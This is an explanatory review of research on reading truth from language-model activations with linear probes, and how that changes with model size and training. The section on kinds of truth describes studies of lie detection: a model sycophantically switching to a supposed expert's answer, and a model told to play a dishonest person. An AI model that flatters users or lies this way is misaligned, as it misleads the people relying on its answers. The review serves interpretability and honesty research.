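# How the Encoding of Truth in Language Models Changes with Model Size

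## How researchers read truth from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which differ in a fairly regular way between true and false sentences. A simple classifier can often detect the difference from the activations alone. That would help catch errors and lies, since readers often cannot tell from the output alone that a confident statement is false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that the pattern becomes more general with size across three of Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). If the trend holds, truth would be easiest to read from the activations of the largest models, whose statements people find hardest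 to check. How far it holds depends on what is measured and what "larger" means.

The first truth classifiers of this kind date from 2022 and 2023. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used a method called contrast-consistent search to find a truth-related signal without true/false labels. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small nonlinear network on labelled statements from six topics. On topics left out of training, it averaged 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the language model. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, fitted linear classifiers to individual components of a 7-billion-parameter model. The best classifier reached 83.3% accuracy on answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

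### Layers, tokens and activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. After each layer, a token's vector is the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a ten-token sentence gives researchers 320 activations to choose from.

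The choice of token is the easier one. In these models, the activation over a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the activation over "Paris" can't reflect whether the claim is true, because "France" comes later. Only activations at the end of the sentence can depend on the whole claim.

Marks and Tegmark tested this on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They gave it a prompt with two labelled example statements, followed by the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and a request for a verdict. They ran the prompt again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the claim true. Then they copied activations from the true run into the false run, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Copying had a large effect at three positions: the city name,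 the end of the statement including its full stop, and the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The end of the statement is the natural place to look for truth, and most later studies read activations there. The full stop works better than the last word, where activations sometimes cluster by the word itself, so that all statements ending in "China" group together whether true or false.

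The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models gathered information about both city and Spanish-translation statements at the full stop, but the 70-billion-parameter model did so only for city statements. A comparison of model sizes that always reads activations at the full stop may therefore underestimate what the largest model encodes.

The choice of layer matters more. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) picked the layer where the variance between activations for true and false statements was largest relative to the variance within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio peaked at layer 12, counting from zero. In Llama-2-7B, it had a clear peak for only one topic, Spanish translations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted a classifier at every layer. The classifiers separated true from false simple factual statements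 almost perfectly starting in the early to middle layers, but did so for arithmetic statements much later, if at all. If truth becomes readable at a different relative depth in a bigger model, researchers who use the same relative depth for every model will mistake the shift for a change in how well the model encodes truth.

### Two ways to fit a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation x by a weight, adds up the products, and classifies the statement as true if the total passes a threshold. The weights form a vector w, and the total, written w·x, measures how far x lies along the direction of w. If the activations for true and false statements separate along w, w is a truth direction.

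Researchers deliberately use a weak probe that cannot look up facts or reason, so when it succeeds, the model's activations must already contain the information in a simple form. Bao and colleagues tested this by replacing the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Their probes' scores on statements about animals fell from perfect to between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

One common way to find w is logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability,

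p(true) = σ(w·(x − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

with μ the average of all training activations, and adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The alternative needs no fitting procedure at all. It takes the average activation of the true statements, subtracts the average of the false ones, and uses the result as the direction:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false), with p(true) = σ(θ·x) once the data have been centred on zero.

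Marks and Tegmark named this the mass-mean probe.

The two methods can disagree, and a toy example with two-number activations shows why. Suppose truth moves an activation sideways, by (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one. Suppose an irrelevant feature, such as whether the city is in Europe, also moves it diagonally, by (2, 2) or (−2, −2). Four statements would then have the following activations.

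| Statement | Label | Activation | Score on θ = (2, 0) | Score on w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, European city | true | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| B, other city | true | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| C, European city | false | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| D, other city | false | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so θ, the difference between the two averages, is (2, 0). This is the direction in which truth shifts the activations, but with a threshold of zero it gets B and C wrong, because geography has a larger effect than truth along that direction. When a line can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between them. Here that direction is (1, −1), which cancels the effect of geography and gets all four statements right.

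The direction that best detects a property, here (1, −1), need not be the one along which the model varies it, here θ. Adding θ to C gives (3, 2), which is A, so the false European statement becomes the true one. Moving C along (1, −1) until its score matches that of a true statement gives (2, 1), where no statement lies. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this difference in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the directions that best changed the model's behaviour were closer to the difference of means than the directions that best detected the concept.

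A correction links the two methods. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations within each class, which records how widely they spread in each direction and which numbers rise and fall together. Scoring with

p(true) = σ(θ·Σ⁻¹x)

discounts directions in which statements of the same class already vary a lot. Marks and Tegmark proved that if both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same spread, the corrected direction Σ⁻¹θ is the one logistic regression finds given unlimited data. In the toy example every entry of Σ is 4, and such a matrix has no inverse. Real studies hit the same problem, since they often have fewer statements than the activation has numbers. Sadeghi and Becker add a constant λ along the diagonal of Σ. With λ = 1 the corrected direction is proportional to (5, −4), which classifies all four statements correctly. As λ shrinks the direction approaches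 (1, −1), and as λ grows it returns to that of θ. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when they test on statements of the kind they trained on, because another dataset may spread in other directions.

The most common measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. In the table, on θ, the true statement A scores above both false statements, C and D, while the true statement B scores above only D. Three of the four comparisons are correct, so the AUROC is 0.75. On (1, −1) it is 1.0. An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, and one near 0 is as informative as one near 1.0 once the sign is flipped. Accuracy can differ from AUROC. With a threshold of zero, θ has an accuracy of only 0.5 on the same four statements.

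### The true/false statements

Marks and Tegmark used simple statements so that a failure would reflect a problem with the probe rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. They built each dataset from fixed templates on a single topic and balanced true and false statements. For cities, they used only places with more than 500,000 inhabitants. They drew the wrong countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed ambiguous translations by hand. The number comparisons use all 1,980 ordered pairs of different numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. Other datasets join two city statements with "and" or "or", and three messier datasets from earlier work serve as harder tests.

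The wording of statements built from fixed templates may reveal the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this risk by training classifiers on the words and letter sequences of each statement, without using a language model.

| Dataset | Example | Accuracy from wording alone (Garg) |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. (false) | 0.46 |
| Cities, negated | The city of Paris is not in Australia. (true) | 0.45 |
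| Spanish translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". (false) | 0.65 |
| Spanish translations, negated | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". (true) | 0.49 |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. (false) | 0.99 |
| Smaller than | Fifty-four is smaller than eighty-one. (true) | 0.97 |

Wording alone is almost enough to separate true number comparisons from false ones, though it is useless for statements about cities. A classifier can learn to treat "ninety-one is" as a sign that a comparison is true and "than ninety-one" as a sign that it is false, without any notion of truth. A probe that separates true from false comparisons therefore provides very little evidence that it detects truth until someone tests it on another topic.

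True statements also tend to be plausible, and language models are trained to predict which text is likely. The log probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gives a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. For the negated versions, the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" the most probable country. Marks and Tegmark added a control set of 10,000 passages of ordinary text that end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained on this set did well on some datasets where plausible statements are mostly true, and worse than chance on datasets where they are mostly false. Probes that classify both kinds of dataset correctly must be using something besides plausibility. They could still be tracking what is widely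 believed rather than what is true, since no statement in the curated datasets is controversial enough to distinguish the two.

### What a probe can show

*Linear separability* is how well a probe distinguishes true from false in new statements of the kind it was trained on. *Transfer* is how well it does so on other topics, sentence forms or tasks, and is usually stronger evidence that the probe is tracking truth. Garg's wording classifiers, trained on the number comparisons, scored 0.49 on Spanish translations, while Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97 on them in both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

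*Robustness to negation* is a kind of transfer worth measuring separately. Inserting "not" into a statement reverses its truth value but keeps its topic and nearly all its words, so a probe that relies on the association between "Paris" and "France" will score false negated statements above true ones. *Causal use* means that the model uses the direction to produce its answers, which researchers test by shifting an activation along the direction and checking whether the answers change. A direction can separate true statements from false ones without affecting the answers. On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues found a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model and the accuracy of that model's own answers.

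### Three senses of "larger"

A larger model has more parameters, but it has often been trained on more text too, and it usually scores higher on standard tests. Each of these differences could change how a model encodes truth. In most model families, researchers cannot separate their effects by comparing models of different sizes.

Pythia, a model family from the research group EleutherAI, is the exception for data. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each. A difference between two Pythia sizes therefore cannot come from their training data. The researchers also released 154 snapshots of each model taken during training, so others can hold size fixed and vary the amount of training data.

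The Llama 2 models differ mainly in size. *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every size was trained on 2 trillion tokens, though the larger models use a different form of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The next generation, Llama 3, was trained on 15 trillion. Comparing a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model therefore mostly compares their training, and a ranking that includes both generations, like the one in Bao and colleagues, orders models more by capability than by size.

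Google trained its larger Gemma models on more data. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) lists 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens for the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 2 trillion for the 1-billion-parameter model and 14 trillion for the 27-billion-parameter model. Gemma's developers also use distillation, in which a small model is trained to match a larger model's output probabilities, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar technique for the small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. A distilled model may have acquired some of the larger model's representations, which would make the effect of size look weaker than it is.

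Even Pythia does not isolate parameter count completely. Its models range from 6 to 36 layers, and their activations from 512 to 5,120 numbers. A wider activation gives the probe more weights. With about 1,100 training statements, a probe with 5,120 weights can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, while a probe with 512 generally cannot, so only scores on unseen statements are comparable. Larger Pythia models are also more capable. The family stops at 12 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, a fiftieth of Llama 3's training data, so evidence about much bigger models has to come from families in which several factors change at once.

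## How cleanly one direction separates true from false as models grow

Within a model family, a probe tested on familiar kinds of statement usually separates true from false more cleanly in the larger models. Small models leave little room for improvement on simple facts, such as the locations of cities, and more on facts they often haven't learned. The evidence that a single direction also captures truth better in larger models is weaker, partly because researchers test this in different ways.

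### Variance between and within the classes

The variance ratio that Bao and colleagues used to choose a layer is also a measure of separation, and it needs no probe. For equal numbers of true and false statements, one form of it is

R = B / W, with B = ½(‖μ(true) − μ‖² + ‖μ(false) − μ‖²),

where μ is the average of all activations and W is the average squared distance between a statement's activation and the average of its class.

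In the earlier toy example with European and other cities, each class average lies at distance 1 from the centre, so B = 1. Every statement lies at a squared distance of 8 from its class average, so W = 8 and R = 0.125. R is low even though the direction (1, −1) separates the classes perfectly. Halving the effect of geography would raise R to 0.5, and the separation would still be perfect. R therefore measures how large the difference between true and false statements is relative to other variation, not how well a probe can detect that difference.

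The ratio R peaked clearly in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Llama-2-7B it did so only for Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues concluded that Llama-2-7B may represent truth separately for each topic. But each of their curves pools affirmative statements, negated statements and statements joined by "and" or "or". If a model shifted true affirmative statements one way and true negated statements the opposite way, the averages for true and false statements would nearly coincide and R would be close to zero, even if a probe could perfectly separate true from false within each form. The flat curves for Llama-2-7B may therefore reflect a problem with negation. The two models also differ more in training than in size.

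Marks and Tegmark compared Llama 2 models of different sizes by plotting their activations along the two directions in which the activations vary most. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false comparisons separated visibly, which shows that the difference between true and false had become one of the main ways in which the activations vary. A probe might well separate true from false comparisons in the smallest model too, since Garg could classify them almost perfectly from their wording alone.

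### The control with random weights

When Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, all their probes fell to near-chance scores. Even a small neural network, which can fit more complex patterns than a linear probe, had an AUROC of only 0.52. The separation therefore depends on training, though it could still reflect plausibility rather than truth. This control covers only one model and one topic. Comparing model sizes would require a control at each size, because wider activations give the probe more weights to fit.

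### Does truth fit on one direction?

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared a single axis with a full linear probe. The axis comes from contrast pairs, two versions of a statement of which exactly one is true, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Subtracting the false version's activation from the true one's gives a difference dᵢ for each pair. The axis is the unit vector v that maximises

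Σᵢ (dᵢ·v)²,

the direction along which the paired statements differ most. The full probe is an ordinary logistic regression on the same activations. Vicidomini tested both on pairs left out of fitting, and obtained these AUROCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model:

| Statements | Pairs | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
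| CounterFact and TruthfulQA, mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

CounterFact is a set of factual statements, many of them obscure, such as the native language of a minor historical figure. Both methods did worse on it than on well-known facts, but the gap between the methods grew by only 0.011. That is within the noise, since the sampling error of a single AUROC with 250 pairs is about 0.022. The gap on the mixed set is too large to be noise. Vicidomini attributes it to the truth direction varying with the material, so that one axis fitted to a mixture is a compromise among several directions.

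The gap between the axis and the full probe can grow without truth occupying more dimensions, although Vicidomini reads a larger gap as a sign that it does. In the toy example, the pairs A–C and B–D both differ by (2, 0), so the axis is horizontal. Its AUROC is 0.75, against 1.0 for the full probe, even though truth shifts the activations along exactly one direction. The gap comes entirely from geography, which the full probe can cancel and the axis can't. A full linear probe also scores statements along a single direction, but a better chosen one. Adding the second-largest direction of difference to the axis raised the AUROC by only 0.003 on CounterFact and 0.013 on the mixed set, so a second truth dimension of that kind explains little of either gap.

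The gap also depends on where researchers read the activation. Vicidomini read it at the full stop, which is the same token in both versions. Without the full stop, the last token is part of the answer, and the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Even the starting vectors, which no layer had yet processed, then gave an average AUROC of 0.534, which shows that the axis partly reflected the identity of the words.

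Researchers can test whether a single direction is enough by comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one, which can combine several directions. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) made this comparison for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On all four datasets, linear probes and small neural networks had nearly identical AUROCs at every layer. At that size, one well-chosen direction captures almost everything a small neural network can find, at least within a single dataset. The comparison doesn't cover smaller or larger models.

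### Knowledge and size in small models

A model can't separate true from false where it has no information about the facts. Vicidomini therefore measured each model's know-rate, the share of 200 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly. A completion counts as correct if the answer appears within eight tokens when the model always outputs the most likely next token. The know-rate is a lower bound, since a model may encode a fact and still continue the prompt in another way. Differences in tokenisation and writing style also make know-rates hard to compare across model families.

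The table gives results on 250 CounterFact pairs. Granite is a family of IBM models, and "instruct" marks a version trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Know-rate | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
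| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Granite 1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite 3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2B instruct | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |

Separability rises with size in all three families that have more than one size, for both the axis and the full probe. The table doesn't support Vicidomini's further claim that the gap shrinks within each family as the know-rate rises. The gap grows slightly from Qwen2.5-0.5B to 1.5B and between the two Granite models, although the know-rate rises in both cases. In Gemma, the instruct version has the lower know-rate and almost no gap. Most changes from one size to the next are too small to interpret.

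A different calculation from the same table gives more support to the idea that truth fits better onto one direction in larger models. When scores are measured from 0.5 instead of zero, the axis achieves 78%, 82% and 87% of the full probe's score in the three Qwen models, from smallest to largest. The share rises from 57% to 71% in Llama 3.2, but only from 53% to 55% in Granite. Instruction training had a larger effect than any of these differences in size, raising the share from 74% to 98% in Gemma-2-2B. If a comparison of sizes mixes base and instruct models, readers could easily mistake this effect for an effect of size.

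Part of the improvement with size probably comes from larger models learning more kinds of fact. Vicidomini sorted CounterFact into 33 relations, such as a person's citizenship or a product's manufacturer, and fitted an axis to each. At least 19 relations had an AUROC above 0.6 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and at least 24 did in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. Across model families, neither size nor know-rate predicts separability well. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, has the same know-rate as Qwen2.5-3B, but the full probe's AUROC is 0.759 for Phi-2 and 0.882 for Qwen2.5-3B.

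### Larger models and other methods

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range of sizes. They trained a logistic regression at every layer of two Gemma models (2 and 7 billion parameters), two Llama 2 models (7 and 13 billion) and five Qwen models (0.5 to 14 billion). Three of their nine datasets contain true and false statements: the city statements, CounterFact and CommonClaim (everyday claims that people labelled).

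Across the nine datasets, which also cover sentiment and reasoning, the highest accuracy at any layer generally rose with model size within each family. Accuracy quickly approached 100% on cities, but was lower on CounterFact and required deeper layers. Accuracy also tended to plateau at a shallower relative depth in larger models. Vicidomini's results on depth are less consistent. The best layer moved from 50% to 36% of the way through the network between the two Llama 3.2 models, but from 46% to 63% between the two Granite models.

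Reporting only the best layer slightly favours larger models, which usually have more layers and so more chances of one scoring well by chance. Vicidomini measured the effect of chance by randomly swapping the labels within each of the 45 pairs of well-known facts and repeating the whole procedure. The best layer then averaged 0.588, above the chance level of 0.5. The inflation should be much smaller for Jin and colleagues, who used 1,496 to 6,000 statements per true/false dataset.

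Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, found a similar trend without fitting a probe. Each layer contains a component called a multilayer perceptron, which adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream:

m = Σᵢ kᵢvᵢ.

Training sets the vectors vᵢ, while the weights kᵢ depend on the text. The TruthV method runs the model on a question followed by each candidate answer in turn. Each vector votes for the answer that produces its highest kᵢ at the last token. The method uses 30 labelled examples to select the most accurate 0.1% of the vectors, and the majority vote among those determines the chosen answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for chat or instruct versions, with averages over ten multiple-choice datasets. The baseline picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

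| Model | Baseline, average | TruthV, average | TruthV, TruthfulQA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.25 | 70.33 | 69.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.05 | 78.36 | 79.68 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.69 | 65.98 | 70.13 |
| Llama-2-13B | 44.18 | 70.23 | 70.38 |

TruthV improves by 8.0 percentage points in Gemma 2 and 4.3 in Llama 2, while the baseline improves by less than 3 in both. On TruthfulQA, the dataset most directly about truth, the larger Llama model is hardly better than the smaller one. In several of the other datasets, the correct answer is the most sensible continuation of a story or the most likely reaction in a social situation, so the average measures more than factual truth.

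The results also provide little evidence about a single truth direction, because TruthV combines the votes of hundreds of vectors, and each vote only compares answers to the same question. When Liu and colleagues pooled the kᵢ values of one of the best vectors across many questions, the values for true and false answers overlapped so heavily that no single threshold could separate them.

### Place, time and grammar

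Studies of features other than truth provide better-controlled evidence on size. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, artworks and news headlines from the activation on the last token of each name or headline. It tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three Llama 2 models. The predictions became more accurate with size in both families. More training text can't explain the improvement in Pythia, because all the Pythia models were trained on the same text.

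Between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, the R² of linear probes (the share of the variation that they predict) rose from 0.881 to 0.911 for places around the world and from 0.564 to 0.746 for the dates of headlines. On world places, the R² of nonlinear probes was only 0.016 higher than that of linear probes in the smallest model and 0.015 higher in the largest. Linear probes could recover more information from the larger models, but that information was not encoded more linearly.

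For places in New York City, R² rose from 0.219 to 0.359. Garg obtained 0.33 from the spelling of the names alone, without a language model. Much of the gain may therefore come from better encoding of the names rather than of the locations. The same problem can arise in studies of truth when a statement's wording reveals whether it is true.

Grammaticality is a closer parallel to truth, since a sentence either is or isn't grammatical. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes in 25 models on 67 datasets, each built around one grammatical phenomenon. The probes' success rate ranged from 13.4% of datasets in Pythia-14M to 94.0% in Qwen3-14B, and parameter count was the best predictor of success. But those two models come from different families and were trained very differently, so the range overstates the effect of size alone.

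### Which families isolate the effect of size

For truth, Llama 2 comes closest to a controlled comparison, because Meta trained every size on the same number of tokens. Jin and colleagues' probes and TruthV both did better on the 13-billion-parameter model than on the 7-billion one, but neither study included the 70-billion one. The Gemma 2 comparison is not controlled, because the 9-billion-parameter model was trained on four times as much text as the 2-billion one. The Qwen comparisons cover the most sizes, but neither Jin and colleagues nor Vicidomini separated the effect of size from other differences in training.

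Pythia would allow the cleanest test of the effect of size, but *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) probes for truth only in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, at different points in training. Each text consisted of four CounterFact statements, with the earlier ones either all true or all false, and a linear probe classified the text as one or the other. The probe's AUROC rose steadily during training, even after the model's memorisation of facts had levelled off. Since the model's size was fixed, this improvement came from training, so part of the trend in Gemma, and perhaps in Qwen, may also come from training rather than parameter count.

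## Whether one truth direction serves many topics and tasks

A probe that separates true from false statements about cities may detect only that words like "Paris" and "France" are closely associated. One can check this by testing the probe on another topic where true statements don't also tend to contain closely associated words, but not by testing it on more city statements. Most of the evidence that larger models have a more general notion of truth comes from one such test.

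### The transfer experiment on Llama 2

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and tested each probe on all their true/false datasets. They used five training sets: city statements, city statements with their negations, "larger than" comparisons, "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons together, and the control set of likely and unlikely text. They fitted a logistic regression and a mass-mean probe on every set, and also used contrast-consistent search on the two sets that pair statements with their opposites.

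The larger models generally had higher average accuracy across the test sets. Accuracy on transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations exceeded 95% in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models with all three methods.

Plausibility could explain that result, because probes trained on the control set also classified the translations accurately. It does not explain transfer to negated translations well, because false statements in that dataset are more probable than true ones. Training on city statements and their negations improved accuracy on the negated translations, while the control probes fail on datasets where false statements are more probable.

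A second transfer test separates the two larger models more clearly. Garg lists Marks and Tegmark's accuracies next to the accuracy that a classifier achieves from wording alone:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

An accuracy of 0.07 means that the probe classified almost every "smaller than" statement the wrong way round. Marks and Tegmark explain such reversals by the presence of two features, and a small calculation shows how this works. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let s be +1 if the first number is the larger of the two and −1 if it is the smaller. Suppose the activation is

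x = (a·t, b·s),

so that a and b measure how strongly the model represents truth and the order of the numbers. In "larger than" statements s always equals t, so the mass-mean direction is θ = (2a, 2b). In "smaller than" statements s equals −t, and the score becomes

θ·x = 2(a² − b²)t.

The probe ranks every false statement above every true one if b exceeds a, but transfers perfectly if a exceeds b. Training on both kinds of comparison makes s unrelated to truth, which leaves θ = (2a, 0), a direction that works for both.

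In these terms, the order of the numbers dominates in the 13-billion-parameter model, while the two features are about equally strong in the 70-billion one. Marks and Tegmark's plots show a similar change. True and false statements separate in opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in a common direction in the 70-billion one. The smaller model still seems to have a general truth direction, since a probe trained on both kinds of comparison reached 0.97 on translations. That direction is less prominent than in the larger model, so a probe trained on a single dataset is more likely to pick up something else.

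The trend has exceptions. The mass-mean probe trained on city statements and their negations did poorly in the 70-billion-parameter model, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. In the 7-billion-parameter model, mass-mean probes did worse than the other two methods, so the apparent benefit of size depends partly on the probe. The experiment covers only factual statements and three models from one family. Marks and Tegmark exclude the correctness of answers to questions, insincere opinions, and false answers that a user has asked for. Several later studies test those cases, but few compare model sizes.

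### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested statements that are true in different senses. Its five datasets cover definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics (verdicts on whether an action is wrong). Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the true and false statements for the first four datasets, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones by hand.

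In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any of the five transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The same probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two further datasets.

One of these contains sycophantic answers, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions without context, then repeated each question with a short biography of a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. An answer counts as a sycophantic lie if the model switched to the expert's choice, and as honest if the expert favoured the model's original answer. The AUROC may be low because the supposed expert changed the model's assessment, which would leave no lie for the probe to detect. The 70-billion-parameter model switched in only 8.5% of cases, and less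 often when it had been confident, which fits this explanation. But the result was much the same when the researchers kept only cases where the model's original answer was correct.

In the other dataset, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements then meet the user's expectation, so the researchers label true statements as lies. With those labels, a probe that detected only factual truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that detected only whether the speaker meets expectations would score near 1. A value of 0.55 therefore suggests the probes respond to a mixture of the two. Probes trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, which is a partial reversal of the kind these labels should produce.

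Ying and colleagues repeated the main tests on smaller models. They did not set out to measure the effect of size, but it appears to be small. Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar pattern of transfers. Probes trained on the four kinds of statement other than ethics scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of both Llama models. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 in the smaller one. Chat training lowered transfer by 0.12 to 0.15, while the difference between the sizes was at most 0.03. In two Qwen models, the effect of chat training appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

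### Are truth directions orthogonal?

The strongest claim against a general truth direction is the title of a 2025 Apple paper by Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They asked models questions from seven datasets and, for each dataset, trained a probe to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. Three datasets test general factual recall, two test reading comprehension or biology, and two contain arithmetic problems. Probes transferred among the recall datasets, but most other transfers failed.

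The researchers compared the probes by their cosine,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones, meaning directions at right angles. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, though two of the recall datasets exceeded 0.7. Pairs with a higher cosine also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59.

The word "orthogonal" overstates this result. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Activations in the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 between two probes would therefore be strong evidence that they have something in common.

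The probes also measure something different from Marks and Tegmark's. If a model gives a wrong answer because it has learned a falsehood, its activations may not mark the answer as false. A probe for correct answers then has to rely on other signs, such as the model's uncertainty, which could well differ between recalling a name and solving an arithmetic problem. The study covers three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, each from a different family, so it provides no evidence on whether the directions converge with size.

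Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure, because it gives equal weight to directions along which activations barely vary. They replace it with

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose an activation has three independent numbers, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the others with 0.1. The directions (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have an ordinary cosine of only 0.1. But almost all the variation in their scores comes from the first number, so the two probes rank statements almost identically, and the corrected cosine is 0.999.

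Across pairs of datasets, the corrected cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The 98% is not very surprising, because the corrected cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe was trained on that kind of statement and classifies it almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate with the first probe's will usually do well too. The result shows that two probes with a low ordinary cosine can still give correlated scores, but it doesn't cast doubt on the failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues observed, because they measured accuracy directly.

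*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compares directions for correctness across model sizes. Each direction is the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers on one of three benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), the biology part of MMLU (a set of exam questions) and TruthfulQA. In Llama models, the largest cosine between any two of these directions was below 0.16 at 1 billion parameters and 0.10 at 8 billion. In Qwen2.5, the cosine between ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA rose from −0.016 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.166 at 7 billion. The cosine between ARC-Challenge and MMLU reached 0.311 at 7 billion. So the directions became slightly more distinct with size in Llama and more alike in Qwen2.5.

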